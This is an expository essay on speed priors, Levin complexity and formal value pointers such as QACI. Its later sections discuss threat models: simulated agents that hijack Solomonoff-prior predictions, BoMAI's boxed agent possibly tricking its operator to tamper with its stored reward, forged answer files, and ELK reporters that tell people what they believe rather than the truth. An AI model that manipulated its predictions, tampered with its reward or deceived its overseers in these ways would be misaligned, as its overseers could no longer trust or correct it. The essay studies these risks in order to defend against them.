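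The starting state raises a similar difficulty. If the universe began with all its matter and energy in an arbitrary arrangement, describing that arrangement might take up to 10⁹⁰ bits, and the brain image would be far shorter. Cosmology gives some reason to expect a simpler beginning. In the inflationary account that Lloyd uses, the part of the universe we can see expanded from a region small enough for its parts to have affected one another. By his formula, that region could hold about one bit when traced back to the Planck scale, though he cautions that the limits may not hold at the very first instant. On the standard account, quantum fluctuations then produced the slight unevenness that grew into galaxies. If the beginning was simple, much of the missing information is therefore in the choice of branch rather than in the starting state.

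The constants of nature could contain still more hidden information. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the number of digits needed to reproduce an exact history grows in proportion to its length. If the constants are arbitrary numbers with endless digits, twenty bits for each won't reproduce 13.8 billion years of events. A recogniser could also search through the possible digits, but this would again increase its running time.

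### Is there room for the simulator?

*To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* objects that no machine inside the universe could carry out such a definition. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for mathematical work on AI alignment.) It argues that chaos makes history impossible to reconstruct exactly, however intelligent the machine is, because slight noise in a simulation soon grows into large errors. In the comments, the author gives the example that no computer will ever determine, to five decimal places, the temperature 500 feet above a certain point in the ocean at the moment the apple touched Newton's scalp.

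A defender of QACI replied that chaos doesn't matter to a machine that simulates the whole past exactly, because chaos only amplifies existing errors and an exact simulation has none. An agent in the Game of Life could simulate its own past exactly if it had enough free space. The defender also suggested that such a machine might fit in our future, since the region of space and time that we can affect is much larger than the region that has affected us. They conceded that finding the exact starting state might take exponential time, but said it also might not.

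This answers the argument from chaos, but the argument about room is harder to answer. By Lloyd's count, a direct quantum simulation of the universe needs at least as many bits as the universe has, so it can't run on only part of the universe. Waiting may not help much, because the universe's expansion is accelerating, and the galaxies that anyone leaving Earth today could ever reach make up only about a twentieth of those in the observable universe. Even if the future is unlimited in time, it may not contain enough matter to hold a complete record of our past. The post's author didn't accept that there would ever be room. Lloyd's figures don't rule out a shortcut that needs less memory, but nobody has described one that would keep every detail.

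### Defined without being run

The defender's other reply was that nobody has to run the definition. An expression can have a definite value that nobody will ever compute, as the starting position in chess does. QACI refers to the whole history of the universe to specify whose answer counts. An AI could form an opinion about that answer without computing it, just as people guess what a neighbour was thinking yesterday without simulating him. This persuaded the post's author, who had thought that the lack of room broke the definition.

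The reply refutes the claim that such a goal is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the definition picks out the intended person. A programmer normally finds mistakes by running the program and checking the output. If QACI's decoder had a flaw, or if its file also appeared somewhere unexpected, the definition would still have an exact value, and there would be no error message to show that it was the wrong one. Researchers can run small versions in toy worlds and prove theorems about the general case, but they can't check who the full version refers to.

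The reply also doesn't explain how an AI would get good estimates. We can make reasonable guesses about a neighbour because we have met him and know a good deal about people. An AI would need comparable evidence about the output of a calculation that covers every possible universe, including those where the file appears by chance. Ordinary knowledge of the person who opens the file on Earth is good evidence if nearly all the weight falls on that history. Otherwise, the AI could know the person very well and still be wrong about its goal.

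## What happens when running time counts as part of a definition's cost?

A program that simulates the universe is a far shorter definition of a person than a stored image of their brain. That comparison counts only length, so the simulation's 10¹²⁰ steps cost nothing. If running time has a price as well, the result depends on how the price rises with the number of steps. *Levin complexity*, written Kt, is the best-known measure that includes both. It adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length:

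Kt(x) = min{ |p| + log₂ t(p, x) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, and the other symbols mean the same as in the definition of K. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the total. The total is therefore about ten bits more than the program's length for a thousand steps, and about twenty bits more for a million.

This is a very small penalty for a slow program. The logarithm comes from a method of searching for programs, and Kt measures how long that search would take.

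### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, published the method in 1973. He recalls that he was excited by Kolmogorov's work on complexity and noticed that a similar construction gave an optimal algorithm, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. In a search problem, a proposed answer is easy to check. Factoring is an example, because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

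*Universal Search* (2003) uses factoring to explain the idea. The method lists all possible programs and gives the first half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, until one of them prints a factor. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, this takes at most 2ⁱ times as long as running that program alone, and nobody has to know which program it is.

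Sharing time by position on the list gives almost none to programs that come late. If the list is in order of length, a ten-bit program could be number 1,500 and get a share of 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. Levin's search instead gives a program of length l a share of 2⁻ˡ, so the same program gets about a thousandth of the time. These shares add up to at most 1, as long as no program is the beginning of another.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version of Levin search that an ordinary computer could carry out by running one program at a time. Each phase of the search has a budget of T steps, and T doubles with each new phase. In each phase, every program of length l up to log₂ T runs from the beginning for T · 2⁻ˡ steps. The search ends when a program prints an answer that passes the check.

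Suppose a ten-bit program needs 1,000 steps, including the check. When the budget is 2¹⁹ steps, the program gets 512 of them and doesn't finish. In the next phase it gets 1,024 and succeeds. All the phases up to that point take fewer than 2²¹ steps, or about two million. In general, the search finds a program of length l and running time t after a small multiple of

2ˡ · t = 2^(l + log₂ t)

steps. The exponent is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, which is the quantity that Kt minimises. Chedid's proof makes the small multiple 2 by assuming that the program uses its last allowance exactly. If it finishes early, the multiple can be almost 4.

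Kt therefore trades length against time at a fixed rate. As Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out in *Frontier Search*, a program that is m bits shorter than another can take 2ᵐ times as long and have the same score. Leaving b bits out of a definition doesn't improve its score if they have to be recovered by trying all 2ᵇ possibilities, because the search multiplies the running time by 2ᵇ and so adds b bits back to the score.

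The same exchange applies to the recogniser that finds a branch of a quantum universe. Finding the branch by plain repetition takes so long that Kt adds back the million bits of directions the recogniser saved. The best known quantum search halves that addition, so half of the saving remains.

The factor of 2ˡ makes Levin's search impractical for all but very short programs. Finding a 100-bit program takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running it. Chedid describes a remedy that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. The search keeps the programs that solved earlier problems, so new programs can call them with a short reference. Each bit this saves halves the search time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, reports that a system of this kind learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks after practising on simpler tasks.

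None of this would let an AI evaluate a value pointer, because nobody can check a proposed answer about what a person would conclude after a thousand years. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* (Hutter, 2002) offers a method that suits pointers better, which starts with a slow program that defines the right answer and searches for a proof that a faster program gives the same results. By Chedid's account, the total time is at most five times the faster program's proven time limit, plus the time needed to find the program and calculate that limit. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the formula allows over 10³⁰⁰ steps for finding it, far more than simulating the universe would take. The method also helps only if a provable shortcut exists.

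### From Kt to speed priors

A speed prior gives strings probabilities rather than the scores that Kt gives them. It resembles the universal prior but puts less weight on programs that run for a long time. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the original speed prior in 2002. His *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* bases it on the postulate that the total probability of everything that can't be computed within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

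He also describes the prior as a procedure with coin tosses. A computer starts with an empty program and an allowance of one step. Whenever it uses up the allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run. When the computer needs another bit of its program, a toss supplies it and the allowance is halved. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. Each extra bit of program reduces this chance twice, because one toss must supply the right bit and another must land heads to restore the allowance.

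Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write Schmidhuber's prior in a form that makes this double charge visible. They call it S_Fast, and they introduce a variant, S_Kt, that charges for length only once. Next to the universal prior M, the formulas are:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Each sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, and ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. A ten-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps contributes 2⁻¹⁰ to M, 2⁻²⁰ to S_Kt and 2⁻³⁰ to S_Fast.

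S_Kt also keeps the total probability of slow strings within Schmidhuber's limit. If a string can't be computed within t steps, every program p for it contributes less than 2^(−|p|)/t. The factors 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1, by the same rule that limits the shares in Levin's search, so the total probability of all such strings is at most 1/t.

### How well speed priors predict

A predictor can use a prior to guess a sequence one bit at a time. Given the bits so far, it compares the probabilities of the two possible next bits and guesses the more likely one. Filan and colleagues prove how well this works when the process generating the sequence is reasonably fast, meaning that its running time for n bits grows no faster than some power of n.

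If the process is deterministic, predictors based on either speed prior make at most a constant multiple of log n errors in the first n bits. If it involves chance, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will make errors, and a predictor based on S_Kt is expected to make at most a constant multiple of √(n log n) more.

Filan and colleagues have no such result for S_Fast and suspect that it would be false. A program that prints a particular random sequence must contain the random bits, and S_Fast counts each of them twice. Their method therefore gives a limit on errors proportional to n, which is no better than saying that the predictor might be wrong every time.

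Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy, but the known methods are extremely slow. They run all programs in phases, as in Levin's search, and add up the contributions until the remainder is too small to matter. For S_Fast, the remainder after k phases is at most 2^(−k), and the computation takes time exponential in the length of the string. For a 100-bit string, the limit on this time is over 10⁶⁰ steps.

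Computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time because its remainder shrinks much more slowly. A huge number of programs slightly too long for phase k might each finish in about k steps and together contribute about 1/k. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, yet may hardly reduce the remainder.

When the sequence comes from a fast deterministic process, the time falls to polynomial for S_Fast and exponential for S_Kt. The polynomial bound for S_Fast can still be enormous, because it includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), where p is the program that generates the sequence. For a 2,000-bit program, that factor is about 10^1,204.

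No method can approximate either prior in polynomial time for every string. Filan and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They suppose that such a method exists and use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor would guess. This sequence can be computed in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only about log n errors on it, but it gets every bit wrong.

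A definition that uses a speed prior can still take a lot of computation to evaluate, even though the prior penalises slow programs. The weights depend on how long each program runs, and in general the only way to find out is to run it.

### The universe program against the stored image

To see how a penalty on running time affects the definition of a person, we can compare two programs that print the same image of one brain. We assume the first is 2,000 bits long and simulates the universe, printing the image after 10¹²⁰ steps, Lloyd's estimate of how many the universe can have performed. The second stores the image in 5 × 10¹⁴ bits and copies it out at one step per bit. The first program's decoder alone could take a million bits, but using 2,000 makes the effect of running time easier to see and doesn't change any of the rankings.

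The short program also has to reproduce every accident that shaped the brain. Schmidhuber believes that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. If he is right, these events add few bits to the program's length, but nobody has found the generator.

The base-2 logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is about 399, so the universe program has a Kt value of about 2,400 bits. The image's running time adds only 49 bits to its 5 × 10¹⁴. The universe program's Kt value is still about 200 billion times smaller. It would exceed the image's only if the program's number of steps had at least about 150 trillion digits.

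The details of the logarithmic penalty make little difference. S_Fast counts length twice, which brings the universe program to about 4,400 bits and the image to 10¹⁵. QACI's quadratic penalty on later states of the universe amounts to adding two bits for each doubling of the number of steps, so 10¹²⁰ steps would add about 800 bits instead of 399.

The penalty for running time makes little difference here. By the bound that Filan and colleagues use for prediction, a predictor that used S_Kt to guess the brain image one bit at a time would make at most about 3,300 errors in 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, compared with at most about 2,800 with the universal prior.

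Three other changes do reverse the ranking:

| How the cost is counted | Universe program | Stored image | Cheaper definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 2,000 bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | Universe program |
| Length plus log₂ of running time (Kt) | 2,400 bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | Universe program |
| Length plus one bit per step | 10¹²⁰ bits | 10¹⁵ bits | Stored image |
| Length, with a cap of 10³¹ steps | Excluded | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | Stored image |
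| Kt on a classical computer | 10⁹⁰ bits | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | Stored image |

If the penalty for running time is proportional to the number of steps, the universe program would win only with a penalty below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶ bits per step.

A hard cap adds no penalty per step, but it excludes every program that runs longer than the limit. The cap in the table is Lloyd's figure for all human-built computers over two years. Any cap below 10¹²⁰ steps that leaves time to copy the image has the same effect.

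The last row keeps the logarithm but replaces Lloyd's quantum computer with a classical one. With every known general method, the classical computer's running time is so long that its logarithm is about 10⁹⁰. This reversal rests on the conjecture that no much faster classical method exists, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Giving length less weight can also reverse the ranking, even if the time term stays logarithmic. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the length with a root of the length when people will run the program often and want it to be quick. With the fifth root, the universe program has the better (lower) score, about 403 compared with about 919 for the image. With the sixth root, the image has the better score, about 331 compared with about 402.

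The right penalty for running time depends on its purpose. Kt measures how long a blind search would take to find a program, which is useful for someone who doesn't have the program yet. But a definition can do very well under Kt even if nobody could ever run it. A designer who has already written a definition wants to know how much time and energy it would take to evaluate. Both roughly double when the number of steps doubles, so a penalty proportional to the steps reflects them more closely. If the designer has a fixed amount of computing time, a cap on the steps works even better.

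### Why speed alone favours a lookup table

If only running time counted, the best way to print a fixed string would be to store it and copy it out, as the brain image program does. For a task with many possible inputs, the fastest program is often a lookup table that holds an answer for each one, such as a chess tablebase.

A pure speed penalty ignores both the size of a lookup table and the work of filling it. A table that answers every possible 300-bit question (about 37 characters of text) with a yes or a no needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ one-bit entries. That is about twice as many bits as the universe could store, by Lloyd's estimate that excludes gravity. If the questions are about what a certain person would approve of, the table is the kind of list that a value pointer replaces.

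A search that considers only speed also fails for a more basic reason. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the cost is the number of steps, with a tiny adjustment for a program's place in the list. The second step of any program then costs more than the first step of a program that hasn't started yet. Because there are infinitely many programs, the search runs each of them for one step and never gets any further. A search that considers only length can get stuck running the first program forever if that program never halts. A usable measure therefore has to count both length and running time.

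Whether a lookup table is the fastest program depends on what counts as time. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses penalties on the depth of a circuit, the running time of a Turing machine and the number of computations, and these can favour different programs. Circuit depth is the number of layers of logic gates that a signal passes through. A general lookup table with N entries needs about log₂ N layers, so a table for 300-bit questions needs about 300. A circuit that only checks whether a number is odd needs just one layer, since it can read the last bit.

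On a simple tape machine, a program can't finish until the machine has read all of it, so a long table is also slow. A machine that can jump straight to the right entry avoids this delay, but in a physical machine, signals still take time to travel. At one entry per cubic nanometre, the table for 300-bit questions would fill a cube about 134,000 light years across, so a signal would take about 134,000 years to cross it. A penalty on a physical machine's running time would rule out such a table even if there were no penalty on its length.

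### The choice of reference machine

The translator that lets one machine run another's programs changes K only by a constant, because it adds the same number of bits to every program. But it can slow some programs more than others, which matters under Kt because Kt also counts running time.

If the new machine takes 1,000 times as many steps to run every program, each program's cost rises by about ten bits, and the programs stay in the same order. On some machines, the slowdown factor grows with the running time. A machine with one work tape may have to keep moving back and forth between distant parts of the tape, which can square the running time. Schmidhuber therefore specifies a machine with several work tapes.

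Squaring the running time doubles its logarithm, which can reverse the order of two programs with similar Kt values. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps, and another has 1,350 bits and runs for 2²⁰ steps. Their Kt values are 1,300 and 1,370 bits, so the slow program's is lower. If the machine squares both running times, the values become 1,600 and 1,390 bits, and the fast program's is lower.

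For the universe program, squaring the running time adds only another 399 bits. A parallel machine that updated every part of the simulated universe at once, with one step for each Planck time, would need about 10⁶¹ steps. That would add about 200 bits, roughly half of the original 399. If each step instead counts as one bit, the running time adds 10⁶¹ bits on the parallel machine, 10¹²⁰ on Lloyd's and 10²⁴⁰ if it is squared. The stored image still has the lower total in every case.

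Filan and colleagues allow for such differences by assuming that their reference machine can simulate any other Turing machine with at most a polynomial slowdown. This multiplies the logarithm of the running time by at most a constant and adds at most a fixed number of bits, so their limits on prediction errors keep the same form. Classical computers can simulate one another this efficiently, but no known method lets a classical computer do the same for every quantum computer.

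In a piece published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber applies the speed prior to the actual universe and predicts that large-scale, general-purpose quantum computers of the kind that could break codes will not work well, because they would require too many computational resources. A working machine of that kind would be strong evidence against his view that our universe comes from a speed prior on a classical computer.

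Whoever writes a formal goal can choose any machine, and Leake and Persson chose a quantum one. With a classical machine and the same kind of running-time penalty, exact simulations of a quantum universe would have almost no weight in the definition, even if we live in such a universe.

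## Does a penalty on running time keep the definition pointed at the right people?

The weights that a definition gives to programs are part of its meaning. QACI takes a weighted average of the answers that a person gives in every universe where its files appear, so the universes with the most weight determine the result. Adding a penalty on running time to reduce the computation needed to evaluate the goal may also change whose answers count.

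An ordinary predictor can recover from a badly chosen prior because programs that predict wrongly lose weight as data comes in, but QACI has no such correction. If two universes contain the same question file and landmarks but lead to different answers, only the prior determines their relative weight, and nothing the AI learns later will change the definition. An AI that realised the weights favoured the wrong universe would have no reason to object, since those weights define its goal. The designer can't solve this with a neutral prior, because every choice of weights suits some circumstances and fails in others.

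### How agents inside a program could shape its output

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior, which ignores running time, would behave very strangely. He imagined people who record a camera's output as a string of bits, use the prior to predict what comes next, and base economically important decisions on the predictions. Much of the weight, he argued, might go to programs that contain agents who want to influence those decisions. Mark Xu expanded this in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument runs as follows:

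1. The universal prior includes a program for every universe that a computer can simulate, and some very short programs produce universes with intelligent life.
2. Some of the inhabitants work out their own physics. They realise that short programs exist which simulate their universe and print whatever happens at some easily described place, such as one cell of a grid at regular intervals.
3. They take control of places like this, and so control what those programs print.
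4. They look for people in other universes who are about to make an important decision with the help of the prior, and they print exactly what those people have observed so far. The program keeps its weight because all its predictions have been right.
5. When the decision comes, they print whatever leads to the outcome they want.

Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one which only predicts. The agents' plan to switch develops from the physics, like everything else they do, so nobody has to write it into the program and it adds no bits.

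The argument works only if such a program is competitive with the intended one, which simulates our universe and reads the camera. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with agents might take about 16 bytes, including the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square and a rule for reading one cell. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The low end is a guess, because nobody has found an 8 × 8 pattern that leads to life, but even 1,000 bytes is only 8,000 bits.

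The intended program might need a million bits for its decoder alone. Agents who want others to read their output can print it in the simplest form, so their program needs almost no decoder. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, makes essentially this point in a review of Xu's essay. The agents can also shorten the address by aiming only at people whose decisions they care about. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions saves 30 to 40 bits.

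Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has a version in which both universes obey the same laws. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes it. In slightly simplified notation, the two programs have these lengths:

original: K(L) + K(s | L) + K(a)

copy: K(L) + K(s′ | L) + K(a′)

L stands for the laws, s and s′ for the starting states of the two universes, and a and a′ for the addresses of the original planet and of a copy. K(s | L) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given L. The copy's total length need not be much longer than the original's. If a civilisation in the other universe builds a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet, each has its own address, and together they have about a trillion times the weight of the original. This assumes that civilisations like ours fairly often build such reconstructions.

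A value pointer would be an unusually attractive target. Xu describes Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to build a utility function and let it control the whole future. By the argument above, that function would probably reflect the wishes of someone in a simulated universe. To capture QACI, the agents would have to reproduce the question file and its landmarks, and then supply an answer from a person they had chosen or altered.

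There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen. Simulating our universe would take resources that the agents could use for something they value directly, and civilisations with opposite aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that some universes have computing power to spare, and that one simple universe might carry most of the weight. Wyeth adds that life in the other universe must evolve fairly quickly, because a very late date may take many bits to specify. That universe must also contain a civilisation that cares a great deal about influencing universes it can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn’t malign 'in practice'".

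Wyeth nevertheless came to take the argument seriously, because the universal prior doesn't account for its user running on a computer. It treats the data as if they could just as well come from the inside of a star. Getting data from a robot's camera then looks like a coincidence that takes many bits to specify, and a simulator interested only in decision-makers would explain it. Wyeth expects a predictor to give this explanation less weight over time, as important moments pass and nobody intervenes. That doesn't help QACI much, because it needs only one answer to its opening question.

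### How much does slowness cost the agents?

The agents have to evolve, study their own physics and simulate ours before their program prints anything useful. A speed prior penalizes the program for the time all of these steps take. Xu thinks this might reduce the agents' influence, though he notes that a universe with very fast agents could still dominate.

A logarithmic penalty on running time reduces the agents' advantage only slightly. Suppose that simulating a universe which in turn simulates ours takes a trillion times as many steps as simulating ours directly. Under Kt, this adds 40 bits. That would cancel the 30 to 40 bits the agents save by choosing their targets, but it would barely reduce a saving of a million bits on the decoder. To cancel that, the nested simulation would have to take 2^1,000,000 times as many steps, a factor with about 300,000 digits.

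Wei Dai's physical reconstructions need even less extra time. Lloyd's formula implies that a universe ten times as old as ours has performed at most 10,000 times as many operations, if its average density hasn't risen. The extra operations add 13 bits to the penalty under Kt and 27 under QACI's quadratic version, whereas a trillion copies are worth 40 bits.

A penalty proportional to the number of steps, or a low enough cap, would exclude both the agents' universe and ours. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person proposes using only programs below a fixed length and running time, and another replies that such a limit will usually rule out our universe. The search would then settle on some fast program that fits the data, perhaps an efficient predictor with its own goals.

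The proposal guarantees that, compared with any program inside the limits, the predictor's total extra error, measured in bits, is at most about the length of that program. But this limits only the sum of the errors over all the data. The critic points out that a program could predict perfectly for years and then make its errors on the one prediction that matters.

A cap on running time also changes what a value pointer refers to. No program within the cap contains the real universe, so the definition would refer to whatever one of those programs gives as the person's answer, rather than to the person in the real universe. That program might be an excellent model of the person, but the cap doesn't require it to be.

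Kosoy expects the attack to work against speed priors too. In her view, it needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's observations, and enough intelligence to reason about who might be simulating it. She thinks a robust defence probably has to change how hypotheses refer to the AI, which penalizing slow programs would not do.

### A penalty that comes with a theorem

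*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a resource penalty on a smaller problem. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximises reward only for the current episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

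This works only if the agent correctly understands what its reward is. In one world-model, the reward might be the number the operator gives, and in another, the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. But an agent that believed the second would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changed the stored number.

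In BoMAI, as in QACI, the prior has to distinguish between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program with an unlimited work tape that it can use freely between episodes, plus a small tape of ℓ cells for computation during an episode. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Each cell adds a penalty of one bit if β is 1/2, and about ten bits if β is 1/1,000. This penalizes memory rather than time, but for a similar purpose. A model of the room can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, whereas a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra cells.

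Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events which the agent's actions caused in the same episode. They prove that

lim(β→0) P[ for some i₀, ν̂ᵢ is benign for every i > i₀ ] = 1

Here ν̂ᵢ is the world-model that the agent finds most probable at the start of episode i. A severe enough penalty brings the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as desired.

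With probability 1, the agent's model eventually predicts the results of its actual behaviour almost perfectly. The probability that it also ends up using no more memory than the true model approaches 1 as β approaches 0. If every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one, the agent's model must be benign when both conditions hold.

That last condition is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that no information leaves the room during an episode, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. To support the memory assumption, they looked at programs that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for learning programs, and found that memory use increased with the size of the environment. This is reasonable evidence that modelling more of the world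 takes more memory, but weak evidence about world-models that contain intelligent agents, because those agents might plan between episodes, when memory use isn't counted, and leave a compact program to run during the next one. The theorem also doesn't estimate i₀, so the agent could be dangerous for a long time before then.

BoMAI's penalty is promising because the intended model, which covers only a room, probably needs less memory than the dangerous one, which also covers the world outside it. QACI is meant to point to a person inside a fully simulated universe, so a penalty severe enough to remove other universes would remove that person too.

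### Could the agents be cheaper than the truth?

BoMAI originally had a prior that penalised computing time. Cohen presented this version in a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered prizes for comments. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for arguing that simulated aliens who predict accurately might have a short description. Cohen later replaced the prior and the assumptions that depended on it, so the exchange is relevant to speed priors but not directly to the published theorem.

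Cohen's case against the aliens was that a simulated world slows everything inside it. He was 97% confident that an algorithm takes at least twice as long there as it would directly on the underlying machine, and 75% confident that evolved life makes it drastically slower. He also argued that a program that predicts well is shorter than one that also later acts against its users.

Christiano answered by comparing program lengths. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to describe, and a fast approximation full of special tricks takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that contains the approximation must include all N bits, while a program with scientists in it needs only the n bits of physics and a few more for the scientists, who can work out the approximation themselves. If n is 2,000 and N is a million, the program with scientists is almost a million bits shorter. Under a logarithmic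 penalty on running time, it would have to be extremely slow to lose that advantage.

Cohen accepted that programs which do science would do well, but said that a program without hidden aims would be even shorter. Christiano asked for a concrete example that no goal-directed agent could beat in both length and speed. Cohen had no complete algorithm to offer but pointed out that many powerful algorithms have short descriptions. Neither could settle the question by argument, because it depends on the lengths and running times of programs that nobody has written.

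They also disagreed about the overhead. Christiano suggested that a flaw in the simulated physics might let the aliens run code directly on the underlying machine at full speed. Wei Dai, following a point of Cohen's, replied that some machines don't allow this. Christiano agreed and thought it would be fine to choose such a machine if that made the prior safer. Cohen explained that each world-model in his prior is its own Turing machine rather than a program run on a universal machine, so an agent inside it has to simulate any new algorithm with the code it already has.

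Wei Dai raised a separate problem about setting the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is very strong, the agent's best model copies random bits to its output, which is harmless but useless. As the penalty weakens, the predictions improve, and at some point they may become dangerous. Cohen proposed starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it gradually. Wei Dai replied that nobody knows how wide the safe and useful range is, or whether it exists, so the designer might overshoot it.

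In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different doubt about the malign-prior argument, in a post indexed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. Nobody can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't simulate people who use it, only people who use some practical substitute. But a practical substitute would be a speed prior, which favours fast programs, because nobody wants to wait while a program simulates a universe. It would therefore give the agents' own slow universe very little weight. Of the two priors, the agents could influence only the universal prior, whose use they couldn't predict. On this view, the argument requires a gap between the computation needed to use a prior and that needed to understand it well enough to manipulate it.

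One respondent compared the agents to an expert on a panel of ten who advise a government. The expert can guess what makes the government trust an adviser, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government. The respondent granted that a prediction method that made perfect use of its computing time would leave no room for manipulation, since no program inside it could predict better in the same time. Real methods are never that efficient. This makes it plausible that they generally leave some room for manipulation, but nobody has shown that they do for agents who need to understand another universe in detail.

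A formal goal avoids part of nostalgebraist's objection. People who use a prior to make predictions have to compute something, so they will probably choose a fast substitute, but a definition can refer to the exact prior without anyone computing it. Agents in a short program would need to know which files the definition looks for and what kind of answer it accepts, but they wouldn't need to simulate anyone evaluating it. An AI that tried to estimate its goal would have to consider whether those agents had succeeded.

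### QACI's defences against forgery

A decoder is a program, so it could compute a file of its own instead of reading one from the world. It might even simulate agents who choose what the file contains. Leake and Persson therefore give less weight to pairs of programs that take a long time to extract the file or to put a new one back. This assumes that decoders that do read the file from the world are reasonably fast, but finding a laptop's memory in a complete description of a universe could be slow. The penalty also doesn't apply to agents who live in the simulated world, because their computation is part of that world's history. They could even benefit from the penalty by storing a forged file where a decoder can read it quickly.

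Forged copies might also appear later in our own universe. Once the question file exists, anyone who has it can write a million more copies in the hope that the definition will pick out one of them. To address this, Leake and Persson count only the closest matches in time for each pair of programs. If a decoder searches for the file wherever it occurs, it should find the original before any later copies.

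This rule compares only matches that the same pair of programs finds. A decoder that includes the address of one forged copy won't work on the original, so the rule doesn't exclude it. The rule also doesn't compare different universes. Wei Dai's trillion reconstructions would be in a universe with a different starting state, where the original file doesn't exist and a forgery could be the earliest match.

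The answer file needs separate protection, because nobody knows its contents in advance. If the file had no distinctive mark, a decoder could find an "answer" in almost any patch of noise, and the AI could write one that suited it. QACI therefore looks for a signature, which a special function generates from a seed. The function has to be practical for people to compute outside the AI, but require too much computation for the AI to evaluate by any method. It should also take longer to compute than the time available to a correct decoder, and different seeds should rarely give the same signature. Leake and Persson suggest a function that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to a classical one.

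The signature depends on the conjecture that the function has no shortcut, and on keeping quantum hardware away from the AI. The second condition may not last, since the AI's one action is supposed to launch a better AI. The time rule helps, because the person's answer should come before anything a later system writes. Agents in another universe are harder to stop. If they can simulate our planet well enough to copy the landmarks, they can probably read how the signature works and compute it on whatever machines their physics allows. Leake and Persson hope for a more formal way to check that neither a decoder nor the AI computes the signature, but they don't have one yet.

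The proposal also favours altered worlds that share as much history as possible with the original. Otherwise, a program could "insert" the new question by switching to a different world, where somebody else answers it. This preference helps keep the right person answering once the search has found them, but it can't help if the search started from a forged copy.

Leake and Persson mention another possible defence. An AI inside somebody else's simulation can probably affect very little of the future. If the answer were a utility function over worlds, the AI might be able to discount the hypotheses in which agents had captured it, because its choices would matter less there. Leake and Persson don't know how to make this work or whether it would help.

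### Truth or what a human would say

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied a related question about penalties on computation. Its problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) starts with an AI that predicts the world very well. People want to train a second program, the reporter, to give them the information the predictor has, but they can train it only with answers they believe are right. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this training doesn't favor telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true.

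A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe given the available evidence. ELK is meant to produce the translator, whereas QACI is supposed to refer to what a person would say. A penalty on computation favors whichever takes less computation, regardless of which one a project needs, so it could help one project and harm the other.

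It isn't clear which reporter needs less computation. The human simulator has to reason through a person's model of the world, while the direct translator has to work with the predictor's. If the predictor is far more capable than any person, its model may be much larger, and then the penalty favours the simulator. But the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while the simulator has to do its own. With difficult enough training questions, the simulator might need more computation than the translator to match human answers. ARC's researchers couldn't rule out that such questions exist, and thought the possibility worth further study.

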